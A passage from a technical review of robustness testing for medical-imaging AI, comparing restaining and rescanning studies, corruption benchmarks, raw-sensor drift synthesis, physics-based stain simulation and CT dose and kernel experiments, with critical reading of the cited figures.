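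A paired test also needs to report sensitivity and specificity, because a model's outputs can agree across scanners and still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls every slide healthy has perfect agreement across scanners but misses every cancer. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded consistency too strongly in training, the network's outlines became less accurate, which they attribute to trivial but consistent outputs.

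### Thirty hospitals and three scanners

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined restaining with rescanning. The task was to distinguish 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, all either sarcomas or conditions that resemble them. For each type, the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England chose one representative case and cut serial sections from a single block. It sent one section of each tumour to each of 30 other hospital laboratories, which used their usual methods to stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard tissue dyes.

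The slides then came back to be scanned on Leica Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech machines. A complete set would have 14 × 30 × 3 = 1,260 images, but the collection has 1,243. Images of the same tumour share the patient, fixation and nominal thickness, but differ in stain, scanner and depth within the block.

The study measured accuracy on other slides. Chai and colleagues trained seven classifiers on 835 slides that the orthopaedic hospital had stained and then scanned on its Aperio machines. Six used foundation models, and the seventh used ResNet50, a conventional network, for comparison. The team tested them on 280 more slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions, also scanned on Aperio machines. The table gives the mean of the accuracies for the 14 diagnoses.

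| Model | One laboratory | 74 institutions | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 | 6.3 |
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 | 6.2 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 | 9.7 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 | 7.1 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 17.4 |
| Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.821 | 0.466 | 35.5 |

Overall accuracy fell significantly for all seven models. Chai and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to staining, but the 813 slides also come from different patients. The slides were in the archive of a specialist orthopaedic hospital, so many of those stained elsewhere were probably referrals, which may be harder to diagnose than the cases in the first test. The other hospitals may also have fixed and cut the tissue differently. However, the orthopaedic hospital had stained roughly a tenth of the collection, which would tend to make the fall smaller.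 The figures are evidence of how these models perform on slides from many places, but they don't measure the effect of stain.

The 30-hospital collection could have provided a much more direct measurement, because every laboratory stained the same 14 tumours. Chai and colleagues used it to study colour and embeddings (the numerical summaries that foundation models produce), but the article gives no diagnostic accuracy for it. The supplement has accuracy tables only for the single-laboratory and multi-institution test sets.

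The colour measurements grouped mainly by scanner and much less by hospital. Colours were fairly consistent in Aperio images but varied widely in 3D-Histech images. In UNI-v2's embeddings, images with the same diagnosis formed a group that split into three parts, one for each scanner. TITAN's embeddings showed little separation by scanner, and neither model's embeddings grouped by hospital.

The collection has only one case of each tumour type, so all the images with a given diagnosis show the same patient's tumour. Chai and colleagues take the clear grouping by diagnosis as a sign that the embeddings capture differences between tumour types, but the embeddings could instead be grouping images by patient. Accuracy figures for this collection would also describe only 14 patients, however many images there are. They could show how often a change of stain alters a diagnosis, but would be weak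 evidence of sensitivity in the wider population.

The team also added 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the 835 training slides. Accuracy on the 813 test slides improved significantly for Path Foundation, UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and ResNet50, but not for TITAN, Virchow or PRISM. The three foundation models that improved became slightly less accurate on slides from the original laboratory. The extra slides introduced new stains, but also new patients from the same archive as the test cases. Training another version with 121 extra slides from the original laboratory would have helped separate these effects.

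A further experiment isolated the effect of the scanner. The team took eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at the orthopaedic hospital, and scanned them on the three machines. This gave 335 images, as one image was unavailable. They trained a separate version of each classifier on each scanner's images, then tested every version on the 280 Aperio slides. UNI-v2 and TITAN performed well whichever scanner's images they were trained on. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 did noticeably worse after training on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech images.

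This experiment changes the scanner used in training, but a hospital usually needs to know how a trained model performs on images from a new scanner. Scanner variation barely affected UNI-v2 and TITAN in the one experiment that isolated it, so the article's claim that it is a dominant source of lost performance is too strong for these two models.

Rescanning slides from other hospitals can help show how much of a model's fall in performance there is due to the scanner. In *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, Swiderska-Chadaj, de Bel and colleagues (2020) developed a cancer detector with an AUC of 0.98 in internal tests. Its AUC was 0.92 on an outside set of 85 slides and 0.83 on another of 50. When the team rescanned both sets on the scanner used for development, the AUC for the smaller set rose to 0.88, recovering a third of the shortfall,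 while the AUC for the larger set slipped to 0.91. The sets are small and the estimates uncertain, but most of the shortfall seems to have come from something other than the scanner, such as the staining or the patients.

### The same laboratory eight months later

A model can fail without a change of hospital. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a network that predicts from a slide of early lung cancer whether the disease will spread to the brain (*Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*). One laboratory prepared the first batch of slides, batch A, in a single day. About eight months later, it cut new sections from the same tissue blocks, 10 to 20 micrometres from the originals, and prepared them as batch B. The study used 154 patients with slides in both batches, 63 of whom had developed metastases.

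The team trained the network on some patients and tested it on others, repeating this with three different groups of 36 test patients. The average AUCs were:

| Training slides | Tested on batch A | Tested on batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Batch B | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The network made useful predictions for new patients within a batch, but was little better than guessing on the other batch. Because the test patients were the same in both columns, a difference in case mix can't explain the result. A label that specified the laboratory, the stain and the scanner model could cover both batches.

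Batch A was visibly darker, and Lin and colleagues suspect that stain caused the failure. They tried to correct it with colour normalisation, in which software adjusts the colours of one set of images to match those of another. Two methods they describe in detail raised the AUC across batches to at most 0.61. One of them, a generative network, also changed how the nuclei looked. Replacing the original network with a foundation model, Prov-GigaPath, did not solve the problem either.

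Swiderska-Chadaj and colleagues had much better results with a similar kind of generative network, which raised the AUC on their two external datasets to 0.98 and 0.97. The difference may be due to the task. Pathologists can see cancer in a prostate biopsy, but they do little or no better than chance at predicting brain metastasis from a lung tumour. A classifier that predicts metastasis presumably relies on fainter features, which a small change in preparation or a colour correction could easily disturb.

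The experiment still doesn't prove that stain was responsible. Section thickness or the condition of the scanner could have changed between the batches. Some trace of the preparation may also have happened to correlate with the outcome within each batch, so that the network looked accurate on new patients from that batch without having learned much about the disease. Staining several batches on different days, each with a random mix of patients, would make such a coincidence less likely and show how much performance normally varies from batch to batch.

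### Crossing stains with scanners

A model may tolerate an unusual stain on one scanner but fail with the same stain on another, so experimenters have to test combinations of stain and scanner. Ochi, Komura and colleagues created the PLISM dataset for this purpose and described it in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (2024). They prepared serial sections containing small samples of 46 human tissue types, stained them with 13 recipes for haematoxylin and eosin, and scanned each on seven machines, which gave 91 whole-slide images. They also photographed the sections through a microscope with six smartphones.

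The team chose the recipes from 64 candidates for a wide range of colours. Two of them leave the tissue in haematoxylin overnight, which is impractical in a clinic. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* (2026) takes its range of realistic stains from PLISM but excludes these two. Extreme stains can reveal how a model fails, but a failure at a stain strength no laboratory uses is a poor guide to where to set the domain's limit.

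Ochi and colleagues compared how much of the colour variation came from the stain and how much from the device. The device accounted for more of the variation in hue (sum of squares 947.5, against 332.7 for the stain), while the stain accounted for more of the variation in saturation (360.3 against 165.7) and brightness (318.9 against 120.7). The analysis included the smartphones, which differed from the scanners in hue more than the scanners differed from one another, so the device would probably matter less among scanners alone.

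PLISM also shows the limits of serial sections. After the team aligned the images, corresponding points in different sections were typically 43 micrometres apart, several times the width of a nucleus. For smartphone and scanner images of the same section, the error was 1 micrometre. PLISM also has only one section for each recipe, so it can't show how much two slides stained with the same recipe differ.

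These limits affect how to interpret comparisons between stains and scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a matching test on PLISM with seven foundation models. Software compared embeddings to match a small patch from one image to the patch from the same place in another image, among 256 candidates. When only the scanner differed, it succeeded 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. When the stain differed, it succeeded 56% to 83% of the time. A change of stain seems to be harder to handle than a change of scanner, but some of the extra errors must come from comparing sections that contain different cells.

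The study then trained the models to give similar embeddings to matching patches, using five of the scanners and ten of the stains. On combinations with the remaining scanners and stains, the success rate rose to at least 99% across scanners and to between 88% and 93% across stains. The test patches came from the same places in the tissue as the training patches, so these results show that the training carried over to new imaging conditions, but not whether it would carry over to new tissue. On a separate set of diagnostic tasks, the models' classifications generally improved, but average calibration worsened for four of the seven.

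## Simulated drift in microscopy

Restaining and rescanning are slow, and a laboratory can only test the stains and scanners it can get. A developer can instead imitate the changes in software. The simplest method alters finished images, such as patches cut from scanned slides, by making them blurrier, darker or noisier. The developer then runs the classifier on the original and altered versions and counts how many results change. Both versions show exactly the same cells, unlike serial sections, and one set of slides can supply hundreds of test conditions. However, a real microscope might never produce the altered images.

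### Altering finished images

Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues applied this method to a prostate cancer detector in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (2021). The detector, which had exceeded 98% accuracy in external validation, sorts patches of tissue about 150 micrometres wide into tumour, benign gland and other benign tissue. The team assembled six datasets from four institutions, each with 50,000 patches of tumour, 50,000 of benign gland and 20,000 of other benign tissue. One dataset came from the detector's training images and served as a control.

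The team altered the images in 12 ways. Nine imitate faults found on real slides: poor focus, distorted tissue, wrong brightness, wrong contrast, unusual staining, dark spots, threads, greasy fingerprints and stray skin-like cells. The other three are JPEG compression, flipping and rotation. Software recalculated the pixels to simulate blur and changes in brightness, while the team copied examples of threads, grease and stray cells from real slides and pasted them over the tissue.

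The mildest blur, from a filter 1 pixel wide, caused the detector to miss 372 of the 50,000 tumour patches, or 0.7%. A filter of that width would normally leave an image unchanged, so these misses may reflect another processing step or a different way of measuring width. At the next level, with a filter 3 pixels wide, the detector missed 2,476 patches, or 4.95%, although pathologists would still find the images tolerable. Stronger blur caused progressively more misses.

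| Change | F1 score after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| Flip | above 0.98 |
| Rotation | above 0.976 |
| Distorted tissue | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Thread across the tissue | as low as 0.92 |
| JPEG quality reduced to 15% | above 0.95 |

The detector's performance dropped suddenly below a JPEG quality of 15%. Many scanners save images at about 80%, which the team used as its baseline, so the detector tolerated far more compression than a laboratory would normally use.

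The team kept only patches that the detector had classified correctly before any change, so the F1 score started at 1.0 and could only stay there or fall. Flipping a patch doesn't alter the diagnosis, but even flips caused some errors, probably because a few patches were so close to the detector's decision boundary that almost any disturbance could push them across it.

The test therefore measures the share of correct decisions the detector retains, not its clinical accuracy. Suppose a detector finds 940 of 1,000 tumour patches. After blurring, it misses 47 of those 940 but finds 12 of the 60 it had missed before, so its sensitivity falls from 94% to 90.5%. A test that starts with the 940 correct patches would give a figure of 95%, the share of them the detector still finds. That figure is neither the new sensitivity nor the size of the fall, so a developer could not compare it with a minimum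 sensitivity of, say, 92%.

A detector can miss ten patches of a large tumour that fills 200 and still flag the patient, but a small tumour may occupy only one or two patches. When Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues examined the tumour patches missed under heavier blur, they found groups with very little tumour and groups with well-differentiated cancer, which resembles benign tissue. Patients with small or low-grade cancers may therefore be at greater risk from poor focus than the average loss suggests.

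Increases in brightness and contrast had an unusually large effect on one dataset. The team found that the operator had adjusted that scanner by eye, while the other scanners used the manufacturers' settings, so a 10% increase started from a different baseline on that machine. A limit such as "no more than 10% brighter" is of little use unless the developer also specifies the baseline, for example by giving the value that blank glass should have.

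### Corruption benchmarks and severity levels

Researchers often use a fixed list of image corruptions so that they can compare models. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019 for everyday photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as having 19 corruptions, each at five severities. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses a medical counterpart, MediMeta-C, which applies seven corruptions at five severities to several types of image, including photographs of blood cells.

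*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests a model that outlines structures in microscope images by altering the images' brightness, contrast, gamma, focus, noise, compression and stain-like colour. The model was relatively stable under blur, noise and compression, but large changes in contrast, brightness and colour did more damage. At the highest contrast level, its Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.88. A version of the score that considers only the edges fell to 0.26. Those outlines might be acceptable for counting cells, but probably not for measuring the shape of nuclei.

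Blur seems to have mattered more for the prostate detector than for this model, but the severity scales differ too much for a direct comparison. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* draws the blur width at severity s at random from between 0.5 and 0.5 + 0.5s pixels. At severity 3, the blur width can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 pixels, so some images will be sharper than images at severity 1. *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction* uses 14 fixed widths from 0.5 to 10 pixels, so a developer can plot performance against blur and see where performance begins to fall.

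Even a blur width fixed in pixels covers a different distance in the tissue depending on the scanner. Two pixels cover 0.5 micrometres on a scan at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, but 1 micrometre at 0.5 micrometres per pixel. A hospital can't measure "severity 3" on its own microscope, so the developer has to translate it into something measurable, such as the sharpness of a test target or the distance from best focus, before the result can help define an operating domain.

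The levels aren't comparable between corruptions either. The benchmark's designers set severity 3 for noise and severity 3 for contrast separately, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that equal levels may affect models differently. A stronger-looking alteration doesn't always do more harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of nine models that take both images and text, found that one type of blur caused the largest drop at its lowest level. *SwordBench* omits ImageNet-C's highest level, severity 5, because the damage often hides the object.

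General-purpose lists can also miss faults that are particular to one type of imaging. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested 40 alterations across eight types of medical image, and 28 of the alterations were specific to one type. Those 28 accounted for most of the worst failures in outlining structures. A blood-smear test based on fog and camera shake might miss how an old batch of dye changes the appearance of a nucleus.

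Some researchers state these limits explicitly. The blood-smear study describes its alterations as stress tests, not validated simulations of a microscope. *EMFE* (2026), which tests a malaria classifier under seven alterations at two strengths, says these tests can't replace images from other microscopes, cameras, staining batches or laboratories. It also runs each altered image through the complete software, including colour normalisation, which is good practice because normalisation might correct the fault or make it worse.

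### Reprocessing raw sensor data

Oala and colleagues simulate drift at an earlier stage by reprocessing the camera sensor's raw measurements with different software settings. This method, which they call drift synthesis, imitates a second laboratory that photographs the same cells with the same optics and sensor but uses another manufacturer's image processing.

The method needs raw data, which most medical image collections lack, so the team created a dataset called Raw-Microscopy. It contains 940 raw patches from stained blood smears, imaged with the microscope described earlier. A trained cytologist sorted them into seven types of white cell, a class for debris and smudged cells, and a class for images that fitted nowhere else. The classes are uneven, with 230 typical lymphocytes but only 18 basophils and 8 band neutrophils. The task is to sort normal cells, so the results give little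 evidence of how well a model would detect leukaemia.

The data model, Φ_Proc, combines the seven processing steps introduced earlier:

Φ_Proc = Φ_GC ∘ Φ_DN ∘ Φ_SH ∘ Φ_CC ∘ Φ_WB ∘ Φ_DM ∘ Φ_BL

The symbol ∘ means that each operation works on the output of the one to its right, so processing begins with Φ_BL and ends with Φ_GC.

| Operation | What it does to the image |
|---|---|
| Black level, Φ_BL | Subtracts a constant from the sensor's readings |
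| Demosaicing, Φ_DM | Estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours |
| White balance, Φ_WB | Multiplies each colour by its own factor |
| Colour correction, Φ_CC | Mixes red, green and blue using a 3 × 3 matrix |
| Sharpening, Φ_SH | Exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels |
| Denoising, Φ_DN | Smooths small random differences |
| Gamma correction, Φ_GC | Raises each value to the power 1/γ, which brightens dark areas if γ is above 1 |

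The order matters because an early change affects every later step. For example, if a pixel has a raw value of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the black level is 0.05, subtraction gives 0.20, and a gamma of 2.2 turns this into 0.48. Without the subtraction, the result is 0.53. The difference varies with the pixel's brightness, so no single brightness adjustment to the finished image would reproduce it.

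Oala and colleagues varied three of the operations and kept the rest fixed. They used three demosaicing methods (bilinear, Malvar and Menon), two sharpening methods (a simple filter and unsharp masking) and two denoising methods (Gaussian and median). This gave 12 pipelines, and running 940 raw patches through each produced 11,280 finished images.

### Physical faithfulness

A test image is physically faithful if some real or modelled imaging process could have produced it from a real measurement. For a pipeline Φ̃_Proc, Oala and colleagues express this as

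ṽ ∈ Φ̃_Proc[X_RAW]

where ṽ is the test image and X_RAW is the set of possible raw measurements. In other words, there must be at least one raw measurement x for which Φ̃_Proc(x) = ṽ. Reprocessed images meet this condition by construction. Images altered after processing may not.

In a microscope, random errors enter at the sensor and pass through every later operation. The sharpening filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four neighbours, which increases independent noise by a factor of √(5² + 4), or about 5.4. Denoising then smooths some of it. Finally, gamma correction stretches dark values and compresses bright ones. With a gamma of 2.2, an error that raises a pixel from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the finished value by 0.046, while an error of the same size at 0.80 changes it by only 0.005. The noise in a finished image therefore tends to be uneven and similar in neighbouring pixels,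 unlike the noise in a benchmark that adds independent errors of equal strength to every pixel.

Counting the values leads to the same conclusion. A raw patch of 256 × 256 pixels contains 65,536 numbers, from which the pipeline computes all 196,608 values in the finished colour image, three for each pixel. This constrains how the colours of neighbouring pixels can relate. Adding independent noise to all 196,608 values will almost certainly violate those constraints, producing an image that the chosen pipeline could not have made from any raw measurement.

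Simulated blur has a similar problem. An out-of-focus lens blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, which then adds noise. Software that blurs a finished image smooths the noise along with the cell, so the result has less noise than a real photograph that is equally out of focus.

As another example, suppose a sensor pixel receives 10,000 photons on average. The number varies randomly by about √10,000 = 100, or 1%. If the lamp dims to a hundredth of its brightness, the pixel receives 100 photons on average, and the number varies by about 10, or 10%. Darkening the finished picture in software would leave the relative noise at 1%. Raw-Microscopy also includes 5,640 versions of its images at six lower light levels. The team simulated these with a model based on the sensor's calibration so that the noise would change realistically.

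Faithfulness depends on which pipelines the tester allows, and a pipeline can be physically possible without being used in any hospital. The 12 pipelines are examples built from published algorithms, not copies of particular microscopes. An unfaithful image can still give a useful estimate if the classifier happens to respond to it as it would to a real fault.

### What drift synthesis found

Oala and colleagues trained a separate ResNet18, a common 18-layer image classifier, for each pipeline and tested it on images from all 12. They kept the training settings the same and used fivefold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

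Accuracy averaged 0.82 when the training and test images came from the same pipeline, and 0.80 when the pipeline changed. Most changes did little harm. The main exception was that classifiers trained on certain pipelines did much worse on images from the one that combined Malvar demosaicing, the simple sharpening filter and median denoising. In a parallel experiment with a network that outlined cars in drone photographs, changing the pipeline reduced the overlap with the correct outlines from 0.71 to 0.65. The effect of processing therefore depends on the task, so the small loss for blood cells may not apply to other diagnostic models.

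The team then tested the same blood-cell classifiers on ten of the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. They excluded fog, snow and others that had no connection with camera processing. Accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.55, a loss of 27 percentage points, compared with 2 for the pipeline changes. The two tests also favoured different classifiers, as this ranking of the training pipelines by average accuracy shows:

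| Rank | Tested on the 12 pipelines | Tested on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malvar, simple filter, median (0.83) | Bilinear, unsharp mask, median (0.63) |
| 2 | Malvar, unsharp mask, median (0.83) | Menon, simple filter, median (0.63) |
| 3 | Malvar, unsharp mask, Gaussian (0.82) | Bilinear, unsharp mask, Gaussian (0.62) |
| 4 | Bilinear, simple filter, median (0.81) | Malvar, simple filter, median (0.62) |
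| 12 | Menon, unsharp mask, Gaussian (0.79) | Menon, unsharp mask, Gaussian (0.58) |

No training pipeline ranks in the top three on both lists. Oala and colleagues conclude that unfaithful tests can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but thin. The best pipeline in the left column is fourth in the right, with the same rounded score as the one in third place, and the same pipeline is last in both. From first to last, the scores differ by only 4 points on the left and 5 on the right. A fifth of the dataset is 188 images, so 4 points is seven or eight images in a test set of that size. Two unrelated rankings of 12 items would have no overlap in their top three 38% of the time. The rank correlation between the full lists is 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The corruption test was thus a poor guide to the pipeline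 test results, but with so few pipelines and such close scores, a larger experiment could produce a different result.

The detailed results also show that the classifier trained on images processed in the same way as the test images came first on only three of the 12 test pipelines. The one trained with Malvar demosaicing, unsharp masking and Gaussian denoising came first on seven. Some of these wins may be due to chance, but they are a reason for developers to test several training pipelines instead of assuming that the one matching the images their model will receive is best.

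### Which test predicts a real change of microscope?

Oala and colleagues describe the loss under corruptions as more than thirteen times the loss under pipeline changes. That ratio is sensitive to rounding. The fall from 0.82 to 0.80 could be 1 to 3 points before rounding, which would put the ratio between about 9 and 27. Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2023) give a factor of ten in *raw2logit*, the documentation for their code.

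More importantly, the ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of severity. The team chose the middle of the five levels and also ran tests at levels 1 and 5, but no measurement shows how any of these levels compares with the difference between two microscopes. A gentler set of corruptions could have produced a loss of 2 points, and a more extreme set of pipelines could have produced a loss of 27. The ratio also depends on which corruptions the team chose. The ten included elastic distortion and zoom blur, which don't correspond to any of the seven processing operations.

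The smaller loss may therefore not be the better prediction. A new microscope usually has a different lens, lamp and sensor as well as different software, and a new laboratory uses a different stain. Drift synthesis with these pipelines leaves out the changes in lens, lamp, sensor and stain. If accuracy at the new laboratory were 0.65, the corruption test would have come closer, even though its images were less realistic.

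A team could photograph the same smears on a second microscope, save both the raw and the finished images, and check whether the pipeline test or the corruption test better predicted the classifier's accuracy there. It could also check which test better predicted the cells the classifier got wrong. This comparison is more demanding, because a simulation can predict the right average accuracy but put the errors on the wrong cells. The Raw-Microscopy images can't be used for either comparison because they all come from one microscope and one supplier's slides.

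Within its scope, drift synthesis still has a clear advantage because it can link a fall in accuracy to a specific processing step. If accuracy falls when only the demosaicing method changes, the developer can name an algorithm that the hospital's software should use or avoid. A fall under "severity 3 noise" does not identify a setting that the hospital could adjust. If every operation is differentiable, the developer can also use gradients to search for harmful settings.

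The method is hard to apply in practice because the developer needs the raw data and an accurate description of the other laboratory's processing, which the manufacturer may not publish. Many cameras and microscopes can export raw readings, but pathology archives generally hold processed files. Software can only estimate the original readings from these files, because sharpening, colour correction and compression discard information. For most existing slide collections, a developer would have to rescan the glass before using the method.

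### Simulating the stain

Stain simulation usually has to start from processed images, but it can still follow the physics of how dye absorbs light. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, use the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the amount of dye to the light that passes through it. If I₀ is the light from clear glass and I the light that passes through the tissue, the optical density is

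OD = −log(I / I₀)

Each dye contributes to the optical density in proportion to its amount. For tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the model is

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

where s_H and s_E describe the colours of the dyes, i_H and i_E describe their amounts at each pixel, and the last term contains any colour that the two dyes don't explain. The software estimates these values, changes the colours or amounts, and converts the result back into an image.

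Suppose a nucleus lets through 40% of the red light. With twice as much dye, it would let through 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, while clear glass, which has no dye, would still let through 100%. A general brightness adjustment that darkened the nucleus to 16% would also darken the clear glass to 40%, which looks like a weak lamp rather than a strong stain. The Beer–Lambert method separates these two faults.

It isn't an exact model of a scanned slide, because the law applies to light and the scanner's software has already processed the stored pixels. Gamma correction alone would do little harm, since it divides every optical density by the same number, but colour mixing, sharpening and clipping distort the relationship in more complicated ways. Schoenpflug and colleagues also remove nearly all of the unexplained colour, and they acknowledge that blood, dead tissue and heavy pigment would need a more complex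 model.

The team selected the weakest and strongest staining from PLISM, the restaining dataset described earlier, along with the stains whose two dyes were most alike and most different in colour. They changed slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer to match each of these targets, and used them to test 306 models for detecting microsatellite instability, the DNA-repair defect that MSIntuit also detects. They had trained 300 of the models using three foundation models, and took the other six from earlier publications.

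| Staining | Models with their highest AUC here | Median change in AUC, in points | Largest fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | – | – |
| Weak | 30 | −0.50 | 4.50 |
| Strong | 127 | +0.12 | 4.36 |
| Dye colours more distinct | 51 | −0.07 | 3.17 |
| Dye colours more alike | 33 | −0.57 | 7.78 |

The typical change was small, but some models changed much more. Across the five conditions, AUC varied by 0.007 for the most stable model and by 0.079 for the least stable. A developer who looked only at the median would conclude that stain hardly matters, even though their own model might be one that loses several points.

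High accuracy on the original slides was only a weak sign of stability. The correlation between AUC and its variation is −0.22 in the article's abstract and −0.28 in its results, so more accurate models tended to vary slightly less. Ten models had both an AUC above 0.90 and a variation below 0.03. The team picked these ten from 306 using the same patients, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic, and a hospital would want to confirm them on new slides.

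Many models did better on slides with simulated strong staining than on the original slides. The darker dye may have made nuclei easier to recognise. The simulation also gave every slide the same overall stain strength, and the models may have done better because this removed some of the natural variation between slides. If so, the result applies to a laboratory that always stains strongly, but not to one whose staining varies from day to day. Simulating the original average strength on every slide would help separate the two explanations.

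Schoenpflug and colleagues measured the difference between the two dye colours as an angle. Their simulations covered 5.0° to 15.9°, but the unaltered test slides reached 23.6°. In PLISM this angle varied more between scanners than between stains, so a simulated change of stain may be closer to a change of scanner. A laboratory that wanted to use the results would have to measure its own slides after scanning them rather than rely on the stain recipe.

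### Adding light and optics

Uneven lighting is fairly simple to model. For *PHOEBI*, Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas (2026) photographed bacteria with a phase-contrast microscope, which makes transparent cells visible without dye. The lamp and condenser left a bright area that faded gradually across each picture, which in effect multiplied the image by a smooth pattern. The researchers estimated this pattern by heavily blurring the picture, then removed the pattern. To simulate this kind of drift, a tester could multiply raw measurements by the pattern from a badly aligned condenser before processing them.

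Optical changes require more calculation to simulate. *OSOG* (2026) presents a simulator that treats light as a wave, calculates how a transparent object shifts that wave, and passes the result through a virtual objective lens. Simulators that treat light as straight rays can't reproduce these shifts. The *OSOG* simulator is meant to create training images of objects such as crystals and unstained cells. A stained blood cell is visible mainly because it absorbs light, so a diagnostic version would also need to model the dye.

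*Integration of Physical Prior Knowledge in Machine Learning Imaging Workflows* (Aversa, 2024) combsined several parts of the chain, though not for microscopy. Aversa turned raw drone photographs into images like those from a planned satellite by simulating its optics and sensor, then varied the settings to find the lowest resolution and signal-to-noise ratio at which a network could still outline objects. This gives a range of measurable optical settings, which a hospital would also need for a microscope. To produce one for blood smears, a team would have to model the dye, lens, sensor and software in that order, and check each model against real slides.

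## Simulated acquisition settings in CT, MRI and mammography

Radiology suits this kind of simulation better than microscopy does. A CT scanner sends x-rays through the patient from many angles and records how much gets through. A computer then reconstructs images from these measurements, called projections. If the hospital has kept the projections, a developer can reconstruct the images with different settings, much as a microscopist can reprocess raw camera data. In MRI, a short equation relates the brightness of each tissue to the timing of the scan, so a developer can calculate how the image would look with other timings. Neither method requires scanning the patient again, which is especially useful with x-rays because each exposure carries some risk.

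### Reconstructing a CT scan again

The main reconstruction setting is the kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. A soft kernel gives a smooth image, while a sharp kernel brings out fine edges but makes noise more visible. The operator also chooses the slice thickness.

In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial lung-screening program on scans of 300 people in Tianjin, China. The scanner had reconstructed each scan with several kernels. Two radiologists agreed that 111 people had a solid or partly solid nodule large enough to record, and the team used the most important nodule in each scan as the reference.

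| Result with 1-millimetre slices | Medium-soft kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Program detected the reference nodule | 87.4% | 82.0% |
| Program agreed with the radiologists on its type | 50 of 57 (87.7%) | 11 of 62 (17.7%) |
| Program found a nodule of the relevant kind somewhere in the scan | 77.5% | 31.5% |

The difference in detection was not statistically significant, but with the sharp kernel the program usually got the nodule type wrong. In one scan, for example, it called a solid nodule calcified. The program excludes calcified nodules when it selects the one that should guide follow-up, which probably explains why sensitivity for the whole scan fell by more than half. A developer who tested only detection would miss these effects of the kernel.

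### Imitating a lower dose

A lower x-ray dose means fewer photons and relatively more noise. Relative noise doubles at a quarter of the dose and is about 3.2 times as high at a tenth. To simulate this, a developer adds noise to the projections before reconstructing them, because reconstruction combines measurements from many angles and gives the noise a texture that depends on the kernel.

Dose and kernel can therefore interact. Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, tested them together on the projections from 100 chest scans. They simulated 25% and 10% of the original dose and reconstructed all three doses with smooth, medium and sharp kernels. They then ran a published lung cancer risk model on the images and compared the five numbers it uses to summarise each scan. The table shows how well these numbers agreed with those from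 the full-dose, medium-kernel images, measured by the concordance correlation coefficient. A coefficient of 1 is perfect agreement, and the team considers anything below 0.8 poor.

| Dose | Smooth kernel | Medium kernel | Sharp kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 | reference | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

The choice between a smooth and a sharp kernel made almost no difference at full dose but a large difference at a tenth of the dose, although the estimates at the lower dose are very uncertain. The interaction was stronger for a set of standard texture measurements. Their agreement was 0.90 when only the kernel changed to sharp and 0.57 when only the dose fell to 25%, but 0.09 when both changed, a drop that a developer would have missed by varying one setting at a time.

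These figures measure the stability of the model's internal numbers, not its diagnostic accuracy. Few of the scans contained the type of nodule the model is meant to assess. The original scans were already low-dose screening scans, and Yadav and colleagues say that a tenth of that dose does not occur in practice. They had no real scans at the reduced doses for comparison, and used open-source reconstruction software whose kernels are similar but not identical to the manufacturer's.

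Developers can test many more combinations of settings if they have the projections. *Are Quantitative Features of Lung Nodules Reproducible* (2019) used the manufacturer's software to make 320 versions of each of 23 chest scans, one for every combination of four doses, ten kernels and eight slice thicknesses. Public data are usually less complete. *RIQE* (2026) uses a collection with simulated doses of 10% for the chest and 25% for the abdomen. Each manufacturer's chest scans also have a sharper kernel and thinner slices than its abdominal scans. If a model did worse on the chest scans, a developer could not tell whether the anatomy, kernel or slice thickness was responsible.

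Dose may matter less for ordinary chest x-rays. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) evaluates 14 classification models on seven kinds of abnormality. Simulated dose reductions changed the AUC by less than 0.005 on average and never by more than 0.014. The patient's position had a larger effect.

### Comparing simulated and real changes in CT

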